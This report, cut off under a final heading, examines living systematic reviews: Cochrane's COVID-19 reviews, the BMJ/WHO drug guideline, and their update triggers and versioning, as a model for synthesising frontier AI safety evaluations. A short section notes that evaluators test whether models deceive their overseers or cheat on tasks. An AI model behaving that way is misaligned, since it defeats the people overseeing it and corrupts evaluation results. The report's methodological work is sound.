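# Living systematic reviews of frontier-model safety evaluations: lessons from COVID-19 on updating, versioning and retraction

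## What a living systematic review is and why AI safety evaluations might need one

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who oversee them. Government institutes and a few independent groups run their own tests. Anyone who wants to know what these tests show about the models now in use has to piece the answer together from company reports, institute reports and preprints (papers released before peer review). Many of these will describe models that their developers have since replaced.

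Medicine's standard tool for combining evidence is the systematic review, which finds, appraises and summarises all the studies on a question using methods stated in advance. A living systematic review is also updated as new studies appear, under rules fixed in advance. Researchers proposed living reviews in 2014 and took them up widely during COVID-19. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) counted 97 living reviews on the disease published by early November 2022, though keeping them current proved harder than starting them.

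### How reviewers make a systematic review

Many of the working rules come from Cochrane, a non-profit network of health researchers and practitioners founded in 1993 and the largest organisation doing this kind of work. A Cochrane review starts with a protocol, a written plan that sets out the question, the kinds of study that qualify, the search and the statistics before the reviewers know the results. According to Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) in *Starting a review*, the plan comes first because reviewers make many judgement calls, and someone who already knows which trials came out well can unintentionally choose criteria that favour them. This protection is only partial because most reviews look back at existing studies, so some knowledge of the results is often unavoidable.

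In the 2022 Cochrane review *Are corticosteroids (anti-inflammatory medicines) given orally or by injection an effective treatment*, for example, Wagner, Griesel and colleagues examined whether these drugs help people with COVID-19. They included only randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and excluded inhaled steroids and treatment for long COVID.

The team then searched journal databases, trial registers and a preprint server, up to 6 January 2022. A search confined to journals could make the drug look better than it is, because researchers may be slower to publish disappointing results or may never publish them. Screening requires at least two people, who decide independently which of the retrieved studies meet the criteria. This is partly why Cochrane will not publish a review by one person. Wagner and colleagues included 16 trials with 9,549 patients.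 They also found 42 trials still running and 23 that had finished but lacked published results or enough information about their design.

The reviewers then extract the data, usually by copying summary figures, such as the number of deaths in each group, from each trial report. Occasionally they can get individual participant data, the trial's record for each patient, which lets them check and reanalyse the results. They also judge each trial's risk of bias by asking, for instance, whether patients or doctors knew who was getting the drug and whether the investigators reported every outcome they had measured.

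Where the trials are similar enough, the reviewers combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis. A network meta-analysis compares many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has tested against each other. The combined result is often a risk ratio, which is the risk of an event in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Wagner and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.90 for death within 30 days, based on 7,898 patients. If 274 of every 1,000 hospital patients would die without the drugs, about 246 would die with them, which is 28 fewer.

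Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, insist that every estimate come with a measure of its uncertainty. The usual measure is a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. Here it ran from 0.84 to 0.97, or between 9 and 44 fewer deaths per 1,000. The whole range lies below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the benefit. The same review's estimate for death within 120 days suggests a larger benefit, with a risk ratio of 0.74, but it is based on 485 patients. Its interval runs from 0.23 to 2.34, so the drugs might cut deaths by three quarters or more than double them.

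The width of the interval also determines how much a study counts in the pooled result. Statisticians first take the natural logarithm of each ratio, because a halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) should cancel out, but their plain average is 1.25. Their logarithms average to zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. The common inverse-variance method then gives each study a weight of 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, calculated by dividing the width of the 95% interval on the log scale by 3.92. The standard error is about 0.037 for the 30-day estimate and 0.59 for the 120-day one. If these estimates came from two single studies of the same outcome, the 120-day estimate would carry roughly 1/260 of the weight of the other.

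A narrow interval can still surround a wrong answer if the trials were badly run. Reviewers therefore finish by rating the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low under a scheme called GRADE. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scheme for Cochrane authors. A body of randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers mark it down for risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecision, patients or treatments that differ from the ones in question, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Wagner and colleagues rated the 30-day result moderate, so they wrote that corticosteroids "probably" reduce deaths slightly. They used "may" for results of low certainty.

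### How quickly reviews go out of date

A full review often appears more than two years after its protocol, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024). New trials continue to be published in the meantime.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) is the standard study of the problem. It tracked 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, to find when new evidence gave a "signal" that each needed updating. A quantitative signal meant that a main result or a mortality result gained or lost statistical significance, or that the size of the effect changed by at least half. A qualitative signal could be news of a harm that would affect what doctors do. The median review lasted 5.5 years without a signal, but 23% had one within two years of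 publication, 15% within one year, and 7% before they were published.

A signal does not mean that a review's conclusion was wrong, and the team judged the need for updating without consulting specialists in each field. Only 4% of the reviews had a signal within a year of the end of their literature search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. This suggests that a good part of the ageing happened between the end of the search and publication. Reviewers can shorten that delay, and the proposal for living reviews directly targeted it.

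### The living version

The idea of regularly updating reviews is older than the term "living systematic review". In 1979 Archie Cochrane, the British doctor for whom the Cochrane network is named, criticised his profession for having no critical summary of all relevant trials, "adapted periodically". The database of trials in pregnancy and childbirth that became the network's model was meant to add new data as they came in. Cochrane (2019) later reported in its guidance for authors that keeping all its reviews current was "impossible in practice".

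In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) reported that the median delay between a study's publication and its inclusion in a review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years in the field of brain and spinal injury. They argued that better ways of updating old reviews one at a time would never close this gap. They proposed keeping each review online as a single lasting document, with a team that continually searches for new studies and adds what it finds. This replaces a burst of work every few years with a moderate, continuous effort by a team whose members change over time. Repeating a significance test each time a trial is added also raises the odds of a false positive.

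They also suggested matching the amount of checking to the size of the change. If a search finds no new studies, the review team would change only the date of the last search. If new studies barely change the estimate, an editor would check the update. If the conclusion changes, the update would go back to peer reviewers. Readers would cite the review by version number or date.

Three years later, Elliott, Synnot and colleagues (2017) defined a living review as one that is "continually updated, incorporating relevant new evidence as it becomes available", and this definition is now in general use. Cochrane turned it into practical duties. While a review is in living mode, its authors search the main databases every month, add important evidence according to rules set beforehand, and tell readers about studies they have found but not yet included. The review's core methods stay the same. A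 team can move an ordinary review into living mode and later take it out again.

A living review relies mainly on two kinds of rule, both set in advance. An update trigger is an event or date that requires a new version. A stopping rule is a condition under which the review leaves living mode. Early trials of the method showed that the choice of trigger makes a large difference to how often new versions appear. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six pilot projects. The team reviewing ways to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables had promised a new version every four months, and published two during the pilot. The team reviewing blood thinners for cancer patients had promised one only when new evidence changed its conclusions, and published none, though it still searched every month and reported the outcome.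 Across the six projects, the review authors' monthly work ranged from five minutes to 32 hours.

Updating a review also means rechecking the studies already in it, because a journal may have retracted, or formally withdrawn, some of them since the last version. In *Updating a review*, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) tell review authors to check for retractions and to remove data that appear wrong or fabricated.

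Given the cost, few questions deserve the treatment. Cochrane took over three conditions from Elliott and colleagues, and a review should meet all of them before it goes into living mode:

- The question is a priority for people with decisions to make. Ideally a guideline or policy is waiting for the answer.
- The existing evidence is uncertain. A conclusion that already has a high GRADE rating is unlikely to move, so there is little point in watching it every month.
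- New evidence is on its way and could change the conclusion.

The corticosteroid review easily met the last of these criteria, with 65 trials still running or awaiting full results. Cochrane also asks whether the team has the people and money to keep the review going, and two team members must be free to screen new studies every month.

### Safety evaluations of frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. To test an ability, evaluators might give the model a computer system with deliberate weaknesses and count how many it exploits. To test a tendency, they might give the model a task that it can complete honestly or by cheating, and count how often it cheats.

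A model's score also depends on how it is tested. During the test, the model works through a scaffold of software, tools and prompts, and a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. So can more attempts or more computing time. Tests also have to be replaced. Once the strongest models all score near the top, the test has reached saturation and evaluators can no longer use it to tell those models apart. They then have to build a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

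Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run most of these tests and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. These cards often omit details a reviewer would want. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research sometimes get access to a model before its release. Their findings may appear on their own websites, in preprints, or in a few paragraphs of the developer's system card, so one round of testing can be reported in two or three places at different lengths.

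AI safety evaluation appears to meet all three of Cochrane's conditions. The question is a priority for decisions because developers have published policies that tie their safeguards, and in some cases a model's release, to test results, and governments draw on the same results. The evidence is uncertain because results depend heavily on the scaffold and on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's best performance. New evidence arrives constantly, with every major release.

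That last condition holds in an unusual way for AI safety evaluations, though. Most of the treated patients in Wagner and colleagues' review received the steroid dexamethasone. The drug did not change between trials, so each new trial made the answer to the same question more precise. A new system card mostly reports on a new model, and may add little to what we know about the previous one, which people may go on using for months.

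## Cochrane's 25 COVID-19 living reviews: the updating rules and how few were kept

Keeping a review current is hard even when its subject stays the same, as a drug does. Cochrane published 25 living reviews on COVID-19, and by June 2023 it had never updated 13 of them. It had already issued detailed guidance in December 2019, after its pilot projects and just before the pandemic, on when a living review needs a new version and what to tell readers between versions. Many of the later problems came from not following this guidance.

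### The rules of December 2019

Under Cochrane's guidance, a living review starts from a baseline, which is an ordinary full review built on a fresh search. It enters living mode when the baseline is published. The team then searches the main databases and clinical trial registers every month, and screens each batch of results before the next one arrives. It can search other sources, such as conference proceedings, every three or six months.

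Cochrane did not expect a new version every month, because it thought putting every version through the full publishing process made this unfeasible. Teams could choose between two update triggers.

Cochrane's preferred rule was to update a review when new evidence was likely to change its conclusions. A team using this rule has to decide whether to try to predict a new trial's effect or add the data and rerun the analysis, and how large a change matters. Cochrane gave no numerical threshold because nobody had established one. It suggested looking for a change in the GRADE rating or the direction of the effect, and for treatments, patient groups or serious side effects that were new to the review.

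The other trigger is a fixed interval, such as every four months, which suits questions where the team expects a lot of new evidence. If the searches have found nothing that would change the conclusions when an update is due, the team may skip that update, but only if its protocol provided for this.

The protocol also has to cover events other than new trials. The authors decide in advance what they will do if a journal retracts an included study, more data from an included study come out, or a drug in the review loses its licence. They also set a stopping rule and a schedule for rechecking their methods, usually once a year.

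Since new versions may be many months apart, the guidance asks for a monthly notice to readers in a table called "What's New". The managing editor, who handles the review for Cochrane, posts it after hearing from the authors what the search found:

- If there is no new evidence, the editor gives the date of the latest search and confirms that the conclusions are up to date.
- If there is new evidence that is unlikely to change the conclusions, the editor gives the number of studies waiting and can link to them. Cochrane's editors must first approve the decision to hold them back.
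- If the new evidence is likely to change the conclusions, the editor announces an update and the month it is due. The monthly searches go on in the meantime, and their results go into the notices too.

Old notices move to a history section, where readers can check month by month whether anyone was still looking.

### What the audit counted

In *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews*, De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) examined how closely the teams had followed the guidance. Turner and McDonald had helped write it, and all three support living reviews, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures. On 1 June 2023 they searched Cochrane's database for COVID-19 reviews containing the word "living". Of the 40 they found, 15 used the word only in phrases such as "people living with dementia". The other 25 were living reviews, most of them about treatments.

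Thirteen of the 25 reviews had only their original version. Eight had one update, and four had more than one, with a maximum of four. The median gap between updates was 410 days.

Nineteen of the 25 reviews specified a trigger for updating. Six of these were due for a new version at fixed intervals of four to six months. Only one of the six, on the risk of blood clots in COVID-19 patients using hormonal contraception, was updated on schedule.

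New versions were also well behind the evidence when published, with a median of 152 days from search to publication. *Are COVID-19 systematic reviews up to date and can we tell?* (McDonald, Turner and colleagues, 2023) found a median delay of 91 days for COVID-19 reviews of all kinds from the first year of the pandemic. Reviews labelled living or rapid were no faster, at 92 days, while those posted as preprints took 37. Some of the gap between Cochrane's figure and the earlier one probably reflects the period, because the median in the earlier study was already rising, from 72 days in July 2020 to 130 in January 2021.

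De Silva and colleagues compared 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still in living mode with a list of trials that Australia's national COVID-19 guideline group maintained. The list held 241 randomised trials that seemed to fit these reviews. The reviews had either included or rejected 118 of them and listed four more as awaiting assessment. The other 119 were missing, and 15 of the 16 reviews lacked at least one trial.

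Some of the 119 trials might have failed a closer check. But the count is fairly cautious, because the auditors had already left out retracted and suspect trials, trials comparing two active drugs, and trials of combined treatments.

The searches had worked well, and all but one of the missing trials came out after them. Sixty-nine, with more than 22,000 participants, came out after the latest version of the review. Another 49, with more than 14,000 participants, came out between the review's submission and its publication, so the review already lacked them when it was published. The remaining one, a preprint of a trial with 64 participants, was already public when the authors ran their search.

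Readers had little chance of finding this out. Twenty of the 25 reviews were still in living mode in June 2023. Sixteen of these included a list of studies found between submission and publication, but only one gave readers a way to see what was found after publication.

### Why the updates stopped

De Silva and colleagues also interviewed six authors, who between them had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews. Seven of the 15 contact authors they invited never replied, so the interviews may underrepresent teams that had lost interest.

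The authors said the emergency made them willing to put in the hours early in the pandemic. Later, normal work resumed, including seeing patients for those who were also practising doctors, and funders withdrew their money. Some teams carried on with money from their own institutions, and the review became one research task among many. Other teams retired their reviews.

Meanwhile, review teams had more and more studies to screen. The number of good studies grew during the pandemic, but the number of poor ones increased faster, especially among studies of diagnostic tests. One team retired its review because new studies repeated the old ones without improving the answer.

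Heron and colleagues ran a living review on people who catch the virus without developing symptoms. Their search in June 2020 produced 688 records to screen, and the next, in February 2021, produced 4,213. This overwhelmed their core team of seven, so they recruited 20 volunteers who each agreed to work at least three hours a month. Reviews of drug trials are easier to run because databases label randomised trials and reviewers can use tested filters to find them.

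Cochrane's editing added to the delay, and submission dates give firmer evidence of this than the interviews do. De Silva and colleagues had these dates for 32 of the 44 published versions. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months. It published none of the 13 later ones that quickly, and 10 took more than six months. The change coincided with a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial process. One author recalled peer review lasting half a year. Another described starting the next update before the previous one was published, because the previous one was already out of date.

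These figures cover only versions that Cochrane published. Some of the updates missing in June 2023 may have been with its editors, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall was due to the authors and how much to Cochrane.

### Whether unchanged conclusions are a good defence

Most of the authors accepted that their searches were out of date but believed that their conclusions still held. Cochrane's guidance partly supports this defence, because it allows a team to go years without a new version while waiting for evidence likely to change its conclusions. The pilot team reviewing blood thinners did this properly by keeping up its monthly searches and notices.

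Most of the COVID-19 teams were in a weaker position. Their searches were out of date, so they had not looked at all the new trials that could change their conclusions. As specialists who followed their field, they may have been making a well-informed guess that their conclusions still held, but the guidance asked for more than that.

There is also some evidence that conclusions changed. Of the 12 reviews with at least one update, six reported in their latest version that their conclusions had changed, two reported that they had not, and four did not report either way. We cannot infer from this that half of the neglected reviews were wrong, because teams that publish only when their conclusions change will naturally report changes. The audit cannot show how many were wrong either, because De Silva and colleagues counted the missing trials without adding them to the reviews' analyses.

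Even if all the authors were right, readers could not have known. Suppose a doctor in June 2023 opened a living review whose latest version was 14 months old. The team might have searched every month since and found nothing important, or it might have disbanded a year earlier. Without the monthly notices, the page would look the same in both cases.

Cochrane's preferred trigger, a change in conclusions, has a weakness. It sets no date for the next version, so readers can't see when an update is overdue, as they could with a fixed schedule. They depend entirely on the notices, and for 19 of the 20 reviews still in living mode, nobody was telling them about later evidence.

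The review authors knew about the problem and disliked it. One said that her team saw no need for further updates but had no way to show this, so "nobody knows what we are thinking". De Silva and colleagues agree that the Cochrane Library, the website where the reviews appear, offers no simple way to post a review's status. The "What's New" table was meant for this, but authors could not post there themselves, and monthly notices for 20 reviews would have meant 240 entries a year for editors who were already behind.

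Some authors had a better argument, that doctors no longer used the treatment and nobody needed the answer. That is a good reason to take a review out of living mode, but only six of the 25 reviews gave any criteria for doing so. De Silva and colleagues warn of "zombie" reviews that are living in name only.

### Other surveys, and two teams that kept pace

Cochrane's record was poor by its own standards but rather good compared with other publishers'. *Characteristics of Living Systematic Review for COVID-19* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) and a study by Heron and colleagues covered COVID-19 living reviews from any publisher. *Past, present and future of living systematic review* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) covered living reviews on all health topics.

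| Survey | Living reviews covered | Up to | Updated at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Silva and colleagues | Cochrane, COVID-19 | June 2023 | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Heron and colleagues | Any publisher, COVID-19 | November 2022 | 34 of 97 (35%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Any publisher, COVID-19 | May 2022 | 15 of 64 (23%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Any publisher, all health topics | October 2021 | 38% |

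The percentages are only roughly comparable. A review published a month before the survey counts as never updated, even though its authors had little time to update it, and the Cochrane reviews had the most time. The surveys also have flaws. Chen and colleagues report that 77% of their reviews had no update and that 34% had regular ones, which cannot both be true. The second figure may refer to planned updates.

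Lack of time does not explain everything, however. Heron and colleagues grouped their reviews by date of first publication. Seven of the nine from the first half of 2020 had an update by November 2022, but only seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021 did, although these had been out for at least 16 months. (Their groups add up to 40 updated reviews and their total is 34, so these numbers may be slightly off.)

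Many teams did not report the rules that make a review living. Of the 64 reviews that Chen and colleagues studied, 26 did not say how often the team would search, and 42 gave no date or criteria for leaving living mode.

*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) gives a more favourable picture. It surveyed 76 living reviews up to April 2021, most of them on COVID-19, and found that the median interval between versions was only 12% longer than planned. But of the 19 reviews that had both a planned interval and at least one update, eight had since gone more than three times that interval without a new version. None of the 76 carried a notice of retirement. Many teams seem to update roughly on schedule for a while, then stop without announcing it.

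Two groups did keep updating. One was the Australian guideline group whose list of trials the audit used as its benchmark, which updated its treatment guidelines weekly. The web page *about living evidence* describes how such guidelines are made. Staff search daily, weekly or monthly, depending on the subject, and add new studies to standing tables of evidence. Panels of clinicians and consumers then consider whether the advice should change, and all 35 member organisations have to agree before it goes online. This demanding approval process did not prevent frequent updates.

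The other was the Pan American Health Organization, the regional health agency for the Americas. Izcovich, Peiris and colleagues (2025) describe the agency's living review of COVID-19 drugs in *Delivering rapid, up-to-date, high-quality evidence is feasible during health emergencies*. The first version, in April 2020, covered 18 treatments and 13 randomised trials. By the end of November 2023 the team had updated it 48 times, about once every four weeks, and it covered 305 treatments and 924 randomised trials.

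The team could do this partly because other people did most of the searching. Epistemonikos, a Chilean foundation, collected over 5.3 million records from more than 40 sources in its database, narrowed them down to about 378,000 reports of original studies, and alerted the reviewers at once when something looked relevant. The reviewers worked through the alerts daily and published on their own website rather than in a journal. They used one search and one publication for all 305 treatments, whereas Cochrane had divided COVID-19 treatments among many reviews that each had to be edited and published separately.

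Health officials also sent the agency questions about particular drugs, and the review informed regional treatment guidelines that Argentina, El Salvador and Peru adapted. This demand probably helped keep the work going after the first urgency had passed, though the account comes from the team itself.

Izcovich and colleagues worked quickly by taking what they acknowledge were "methodological shortcuts". They checked some of their judgements about the quality of trials against those of similar projects, whereas a Cochrane team would have two people judge every trial independently. They did not formally assess whether unfavourable trials had gone unpublished. For most of the 305 treatments, the certainty of the evidence was very low, so the effect remained unknown. Frequent updates gave readers the trial results promptly but could not make up for small or badly run trials.

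### Ways of telling readers where a review stands

A team that cannot publish a new version every few weeks can still tell readers that it is searching for new studies. De Silva and colleagues point to three groups that did this.

Cochrane's review of e-cigarettes for giving up smoking used the version history in the Cochrane Library. After each monthly search, new studies were listed there as an amendment, and they were later included in a full update. This is close to what everyone was asked to do in the 2019 guidance, and it shows that the existing website could support the practice when authors and editors both did the work required of them.

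The Paxlovid review team recorded what its searches found between versions in a public spreadsheet outside the website. The spreadsheet was on the Open Science Framework, a free site for sharing research files. Of the 20 reviews, only this one, on an antiviral pill, let readers follow the evidence after publication. The team could add entries without an editor, but readers had to know that the spreadsheet existed.

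*Annals of Internal Medicine*, an American medical journal, changed its format to publish a short update alert when a living review's conclusions stayed the same and a major update when they changed. A review of face masks had reached its eighth alert by September 2022, and its major update in 2023 was labelled as final, so readers knew that the work had ended. Another review in the journal, on whether common blood-pressure drugs affect the risk from COVID-19, went through nine versions in under nine months, according to Zheng and colleagues. With an alert, the journal could report that someone had looked for new evidence without the much longer job of rewriting the review, whereas a Cochrane update combines the two.

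None of these methods proves that the authors judged the new studies correctly. A reader who sees three new trials beside the words "unlikely to change conclusions" can look up the trials but still has to trust the authors' judgment, which is why the 2019 guidance called for an editor to approve the decision.

In 2016, Cochrane considered a simpler solution, which was to label each review "Up to date", "Update pending" or "No update planned" and give a reason. De Silva and colleagues report that Cochrane never implemented the scheme, and they would like a similar one for living reviews. They also want authors to summarise in the abstract what has changed since the last version. PRISMA-LSR, a reporting standard for living reviews, has existed since November 2024, and Cochrane offers a training module that covers update triggers and how to tell readers a review's status.

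A label such as "Up to date" stays on the page until someone changes it, even if the review team has disbanded. The date of the last search is more reliable because readers can see how old it is. Yet McDonald and colleagues found no search date in the abstracts of 106 of their 246 COVID-19 reviews.

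## The BMJ drug review and the WHO guideline: what prompted each new version and how versions were recorded

During the pandemic, *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a living review of COVID-19 drugs alongside the treatment guideline that the World Health Organization (WHO) based on it. The review went through five versions, as many as the most frequently updated of Cochrane's 25 reviews. The journal published fourteen versions of the guideline, and WHO has continued it since. WHO explained in the guideline what had prompted a new version, which was often something other than a new trial.

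### What changed from version to version

Siemieniuk, Bartoszko and colleagues (2020) used a network meta-analysis in *Drug treatments for covid-19* because few trials had tested the drugs against each other. They searched WHO's database of COVID-19 research every weekday and used a machine-learning filter to pick out randomised trials. By the fifth version they had screened 79,601 titles and abstracts and found 463 trials with 166,581 patients.

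From the start, the review served WHO's guideline panel, which helped choose the outcomes, asked for analyses of particular groups of patients and approved the main decisions about combining data. Several people, including Siemieniuk, worked on both the review and the guideline.

The table gives the main versions. Interleukin-6 inhibitors and baricitinib are drugs that damp down inflammation, while remdesivir and Paxlovid (nirmatrelvir-ritonavir) are antivirals.

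| Date | New version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2020 | Review 1 | Corticosteroids the only drugs shown to reduce deaths |
| 2 September 2020 | Guideline 1 | Advice to use corticosteroids in severe illness but not in milder cases |
| 20 November 2020 | Guideline 2 | Advice against remdesivir |
| 17 December 2020 | Review 3, guideline 3 | Hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug lopinavir-ritonavir may not reduce deaths; advice against both |
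| 31 March 2021 | Review 4, guideline 4 | Interleukin-6 inhibitors probably reduce the need for ventilation; ivermectin only in clinical trials |
| 6 July 2021 | Guideline 5 | Advice to use interleukin-6 inhibitors in severe illness |
| 14 January 2022 | Guideline 8 | Advice to use baricitinib in severe illness |
| 22 April 2022 | Guideline 10 | Advice to use Paxlovid or remdesivir in mild illness if the risk of hospital admission is high |
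| June 2022 | Review 5 | Interleukin-6 inhibitors probably reduce deaths if given with corticosteroids; hydroxychloroquine probably increases the need for ventilation |
| 16 September 2022 | Guideline 12 | Baricitinib and interleukin-6 inhibitors may be given together |
| 10 November 2023 | Guideline 14 | New risk groups for mild illness and a lower threshold for a worthwhile benefit |

Corticosteroids remained beneficial throughout, although the estimate fell from 37 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients in the first version, as the NHS's *Drug treatments for covid-19* summarised it, to 23 fewer in the fifth. Conclusions about some other drugs changed. The third version found that tocilizumab, an interleukin-6 inhibitor, might not reduce deaths or ventilation. By the fifth version, the reviewers had separated patients who also took corticosteroids from those who did not, and estimated 23 fewer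 deaths per 1,000 in the first group and probably no benefit in the second. The fourth version suggested that colchicine, a gout drug, might save lives, but the fifth found that it probably had no important benefit.

### How WHO decided when to update

WHO (2021) set out its procedure in the guideline's fourth version. Information specialists watched for new trials every day. When they found evidence that might change practice, or when international interest in a drug was growing, a standing steering committee at WHO decided whether to start work on a recommendation. It had three criteria, any one of which was enough:

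- The recommendation was likely to change practice.
- There were enough data from randomised trials for a good review.
- The question mattered to a global audience.

Once the committee had decided to go ahead, the reviewers analysed the evidence and a separate panel wrote the advice. According to slides by Diaz (2023), who led WHO's clinical team, the panel had 30 to 40 members from all WHO regions, including patients and ethicists, with no financial or intellectual conflicts of interest. External reviewers and another WHO committee then checked the advice. WHO aimed to publish the guideline within one month of the trial that started the process.

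These criteria are much looser than Cochrane's triggers. None includes a number or a date, and it's hard to think of a widely used drug that would fail the third. Because they allowed the committee to act but never required it to, they are not really update triggers in this report's terms.

Under this arrangement, the gaps between the first thirteen versions still never exceeded four months, whereas the median gap between updates of Cochrane's reviews was 410 days. A committee can also respond to events that nobody thought to write into a protocol. But as with Cochrane's preferred trigger, readers could not tell when a version was overdue, even when ten months passed between the thirteenth and the fourteenth.

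WHO partly made up for this by including a section on what had prompted the new version. The fourteenth version also listed the drugs that the panel planned to consider next. WHO therefore explained its updates, but not its decisions to wait.

### New trials and public attention

Baricitinib is a clear example of a trial prompting an update. The panel had recommended adding either baricitinib or an interleukin-6 inhibitor to corticosteroids, but wanted evidence that combining all three helped before recommending it. RECOVERY, a very large British trial, then reported on 8,156 patients in its baricitinib comparison. Baricitinib worked about as well in patients already taking the other two drugs, and WHO changed its advice in September 2022.

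No such trial prompted the ivermectin recommendation of March 2021. WHO named "increased international attention" to this cheap antiparasitic drug as the trigger. Doctors in some countries were already using it widely for COVID-19, and there was pressure elsewhere to do the same. The reviewers pooled 16 trials with 2,407 participants and rated the certainty of the evidence on deaths, ventilation and hospital admission as very low. The panel advised doctors to use the drug only in clinical trials, and published this advice eight weeks after its first meeting on the subject.

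If WHO had waited for a convincing trial, it would have had nothing to publish while governments and doctors were deciding whether to use ivermectin. A clear statement that nobody knows whether a drug works is useful to people under pressure to prescribe it. But attention to a drug is a poor guide to whether the evidence has changed, and enthusiasts can generate that attention. I think the ivermectin decision was defensible mainly because the panel applied its usual standards once the process had started.

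New trials eventually settled part of the question. In November 2023 the panel recommended against ivermectin for patients whose illness was not severe.

### When the virus changed and the trials did not

Sotrovimab is a laboratory-made antibody that sticks to the virus and stops it entering cells. WHO first issued advice on it in January 2022, and a year later strongly recommended against it. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) explains that the original trial results were still accurate but no longer applied, because the virus had mutated and almost nobody was catching the variants in those trials. The panel reached the same conclusion about casirivimab-imdevimab, another antibody treatment.

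The panel had no new trials in patients, so it relied on laboratory tests in which the antibodies neutralised the new variants poorly. It accepted these results as enough to rule out a benefit, but said that any new antibody would need clinical trials to establish one, however good its laboratory results.

AI evaluators could also use the panel's uneven standard when a developer replaces a model. They might withdraw a reassuring conclusion after a quick test but require a full evaluation to restore it.

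Agarwal and colleagues list six triggers for the fourteenth version of the guideline, published in November 2023. Only two were new trial data, on ivermectin and on an antiviral called VV116. Two others were new, lower estimates of how many patients with mild illness would end up in hospital, and a new threshold for how large a benefit had to be to matter. BMJ Group's *New recommendations reflect the evolving nature of the virus* (2023) attributes the lower risks to changes in the virus and to immunity from vaccination.

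The panel now put the risk of admission at 60 per 1,000 for people with seriously weakened immune systems, 30 per 1,000 for groups such as the over-65s and people with diabetes, and 5 per 1,000 for everyone else. It also lowered the reduction in admissions it regarded as important from 60 per 1,000 (6%) to 15 per 1,000 (1.5%).

The effect of these changes is clearest when the trial results are held constant. In the review's fifth version, Paxlovid had an odds ratio of 0.13 for hospital admission. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a 6% risk is odds of about 0.064. Multiplying by 0.13 gives odds of 0.0083, or a risk of about 0.8%. Paxlovid would therefore prevent about 52 of the 60 admissions. The table repeats this calculation for three antivirals and adds the panel's advice. The panel worked from later data, so its estimates would differ somewhat.

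| Drug | High risk (60 per 1,000) | Moderate risk (30 per 1,000) | Low risk (5 per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxlovid | 52 fewer; strongly for | 26 fewer; conditionally for | 4 fewer; conditionally against |
| Remdesivir | 44 fewer; conditionally for | 22 fewer; conditionally against | 4 fewer; strongly against |
| Molnupiravir | 27 fewer; conditionally for | 14 fewer; conditionally against | 2 fewer; strongly against |

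The same trial results lead to different advice depending on the patient's starting risk. The panel also considers factors other than the threshold. It advised against remdesivir for patients at moderate risk, even though the drug meets the threshold for them, partly because it requires three days of infusions.

Under the new risk estimates, even a drug that prevented every admission in the high-risk group would only just have met the old threshold. The panel justified lowering it by citing lower rates of serious illness, better supplies of the drugs and more confidence in their safety. These are sensible reasons to accept a smaller benefit, but the panel had found no evidence of what patients consider important. Agarwal, Agoritsas and colleagues say in *Therapeutics for COVID-19* that it polled its own members instead. The new threshold was a value judgement, and the panel listed it as a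 separate trigger, which let readers see that and disagree.

### How readers could tell the versions apart

Each document kept one permanent address in *The BMJ*, where each new version replaced the last and the journal stored old versions as supplements. The journal also announced updates in short separate notices. For example, *Update to living systematic review on drug treatments for covid-19* (2021) lists in one paragraph the drugs new to the fourth version and the findings on them. The fifth version of the review had a box summarising the changes since the fourth.

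Siemieniuk and colleagues asked anyone citing the review to consider adding the version number and access date. The standard citation gives the year as 2020 for all five versions, so without these details readers may not be able to tell whether a citation for the finding on interleukin-6 inhibitors refers to the discouraging third version or the favourable fifth.

The journal counted updates, so "update 4" of the review is its fifth version and "update 13" of the guideline is its fourteenth. The dates recorded for a version could also differ. WHO's list dates the guideline's third version to 17 December 2020, the supplements page of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020) gives 15 December, and one passage in WHO's fourth version gives 12 December. A few days' difference could matter to someone trying to establish what WHO was advising on a particular day, though it hardly matters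 to a doctor.

The guideline also dated its advice on each drug separately. A reader of the fourteenth version could see that the panel had just revised its advice on remdesivir, and that its advice on corticosteroids in mild illness had not changed since September 2020. Separate dates are more informative than a single date for the whole guideline, but they record only changes to the advice, so a reader can't tell from them when anyone last checked it.

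Changes of method were harder to spot. In the fifth version, the reviewers dropped several outcomes and switched all the rest to a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between trials. They explained this in the methods section, but the box of changes covered only new trials and findings. A reader comparing the fourth and fifth versions could easily attribute every difference to new evidence.

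### The delay in the fifth version

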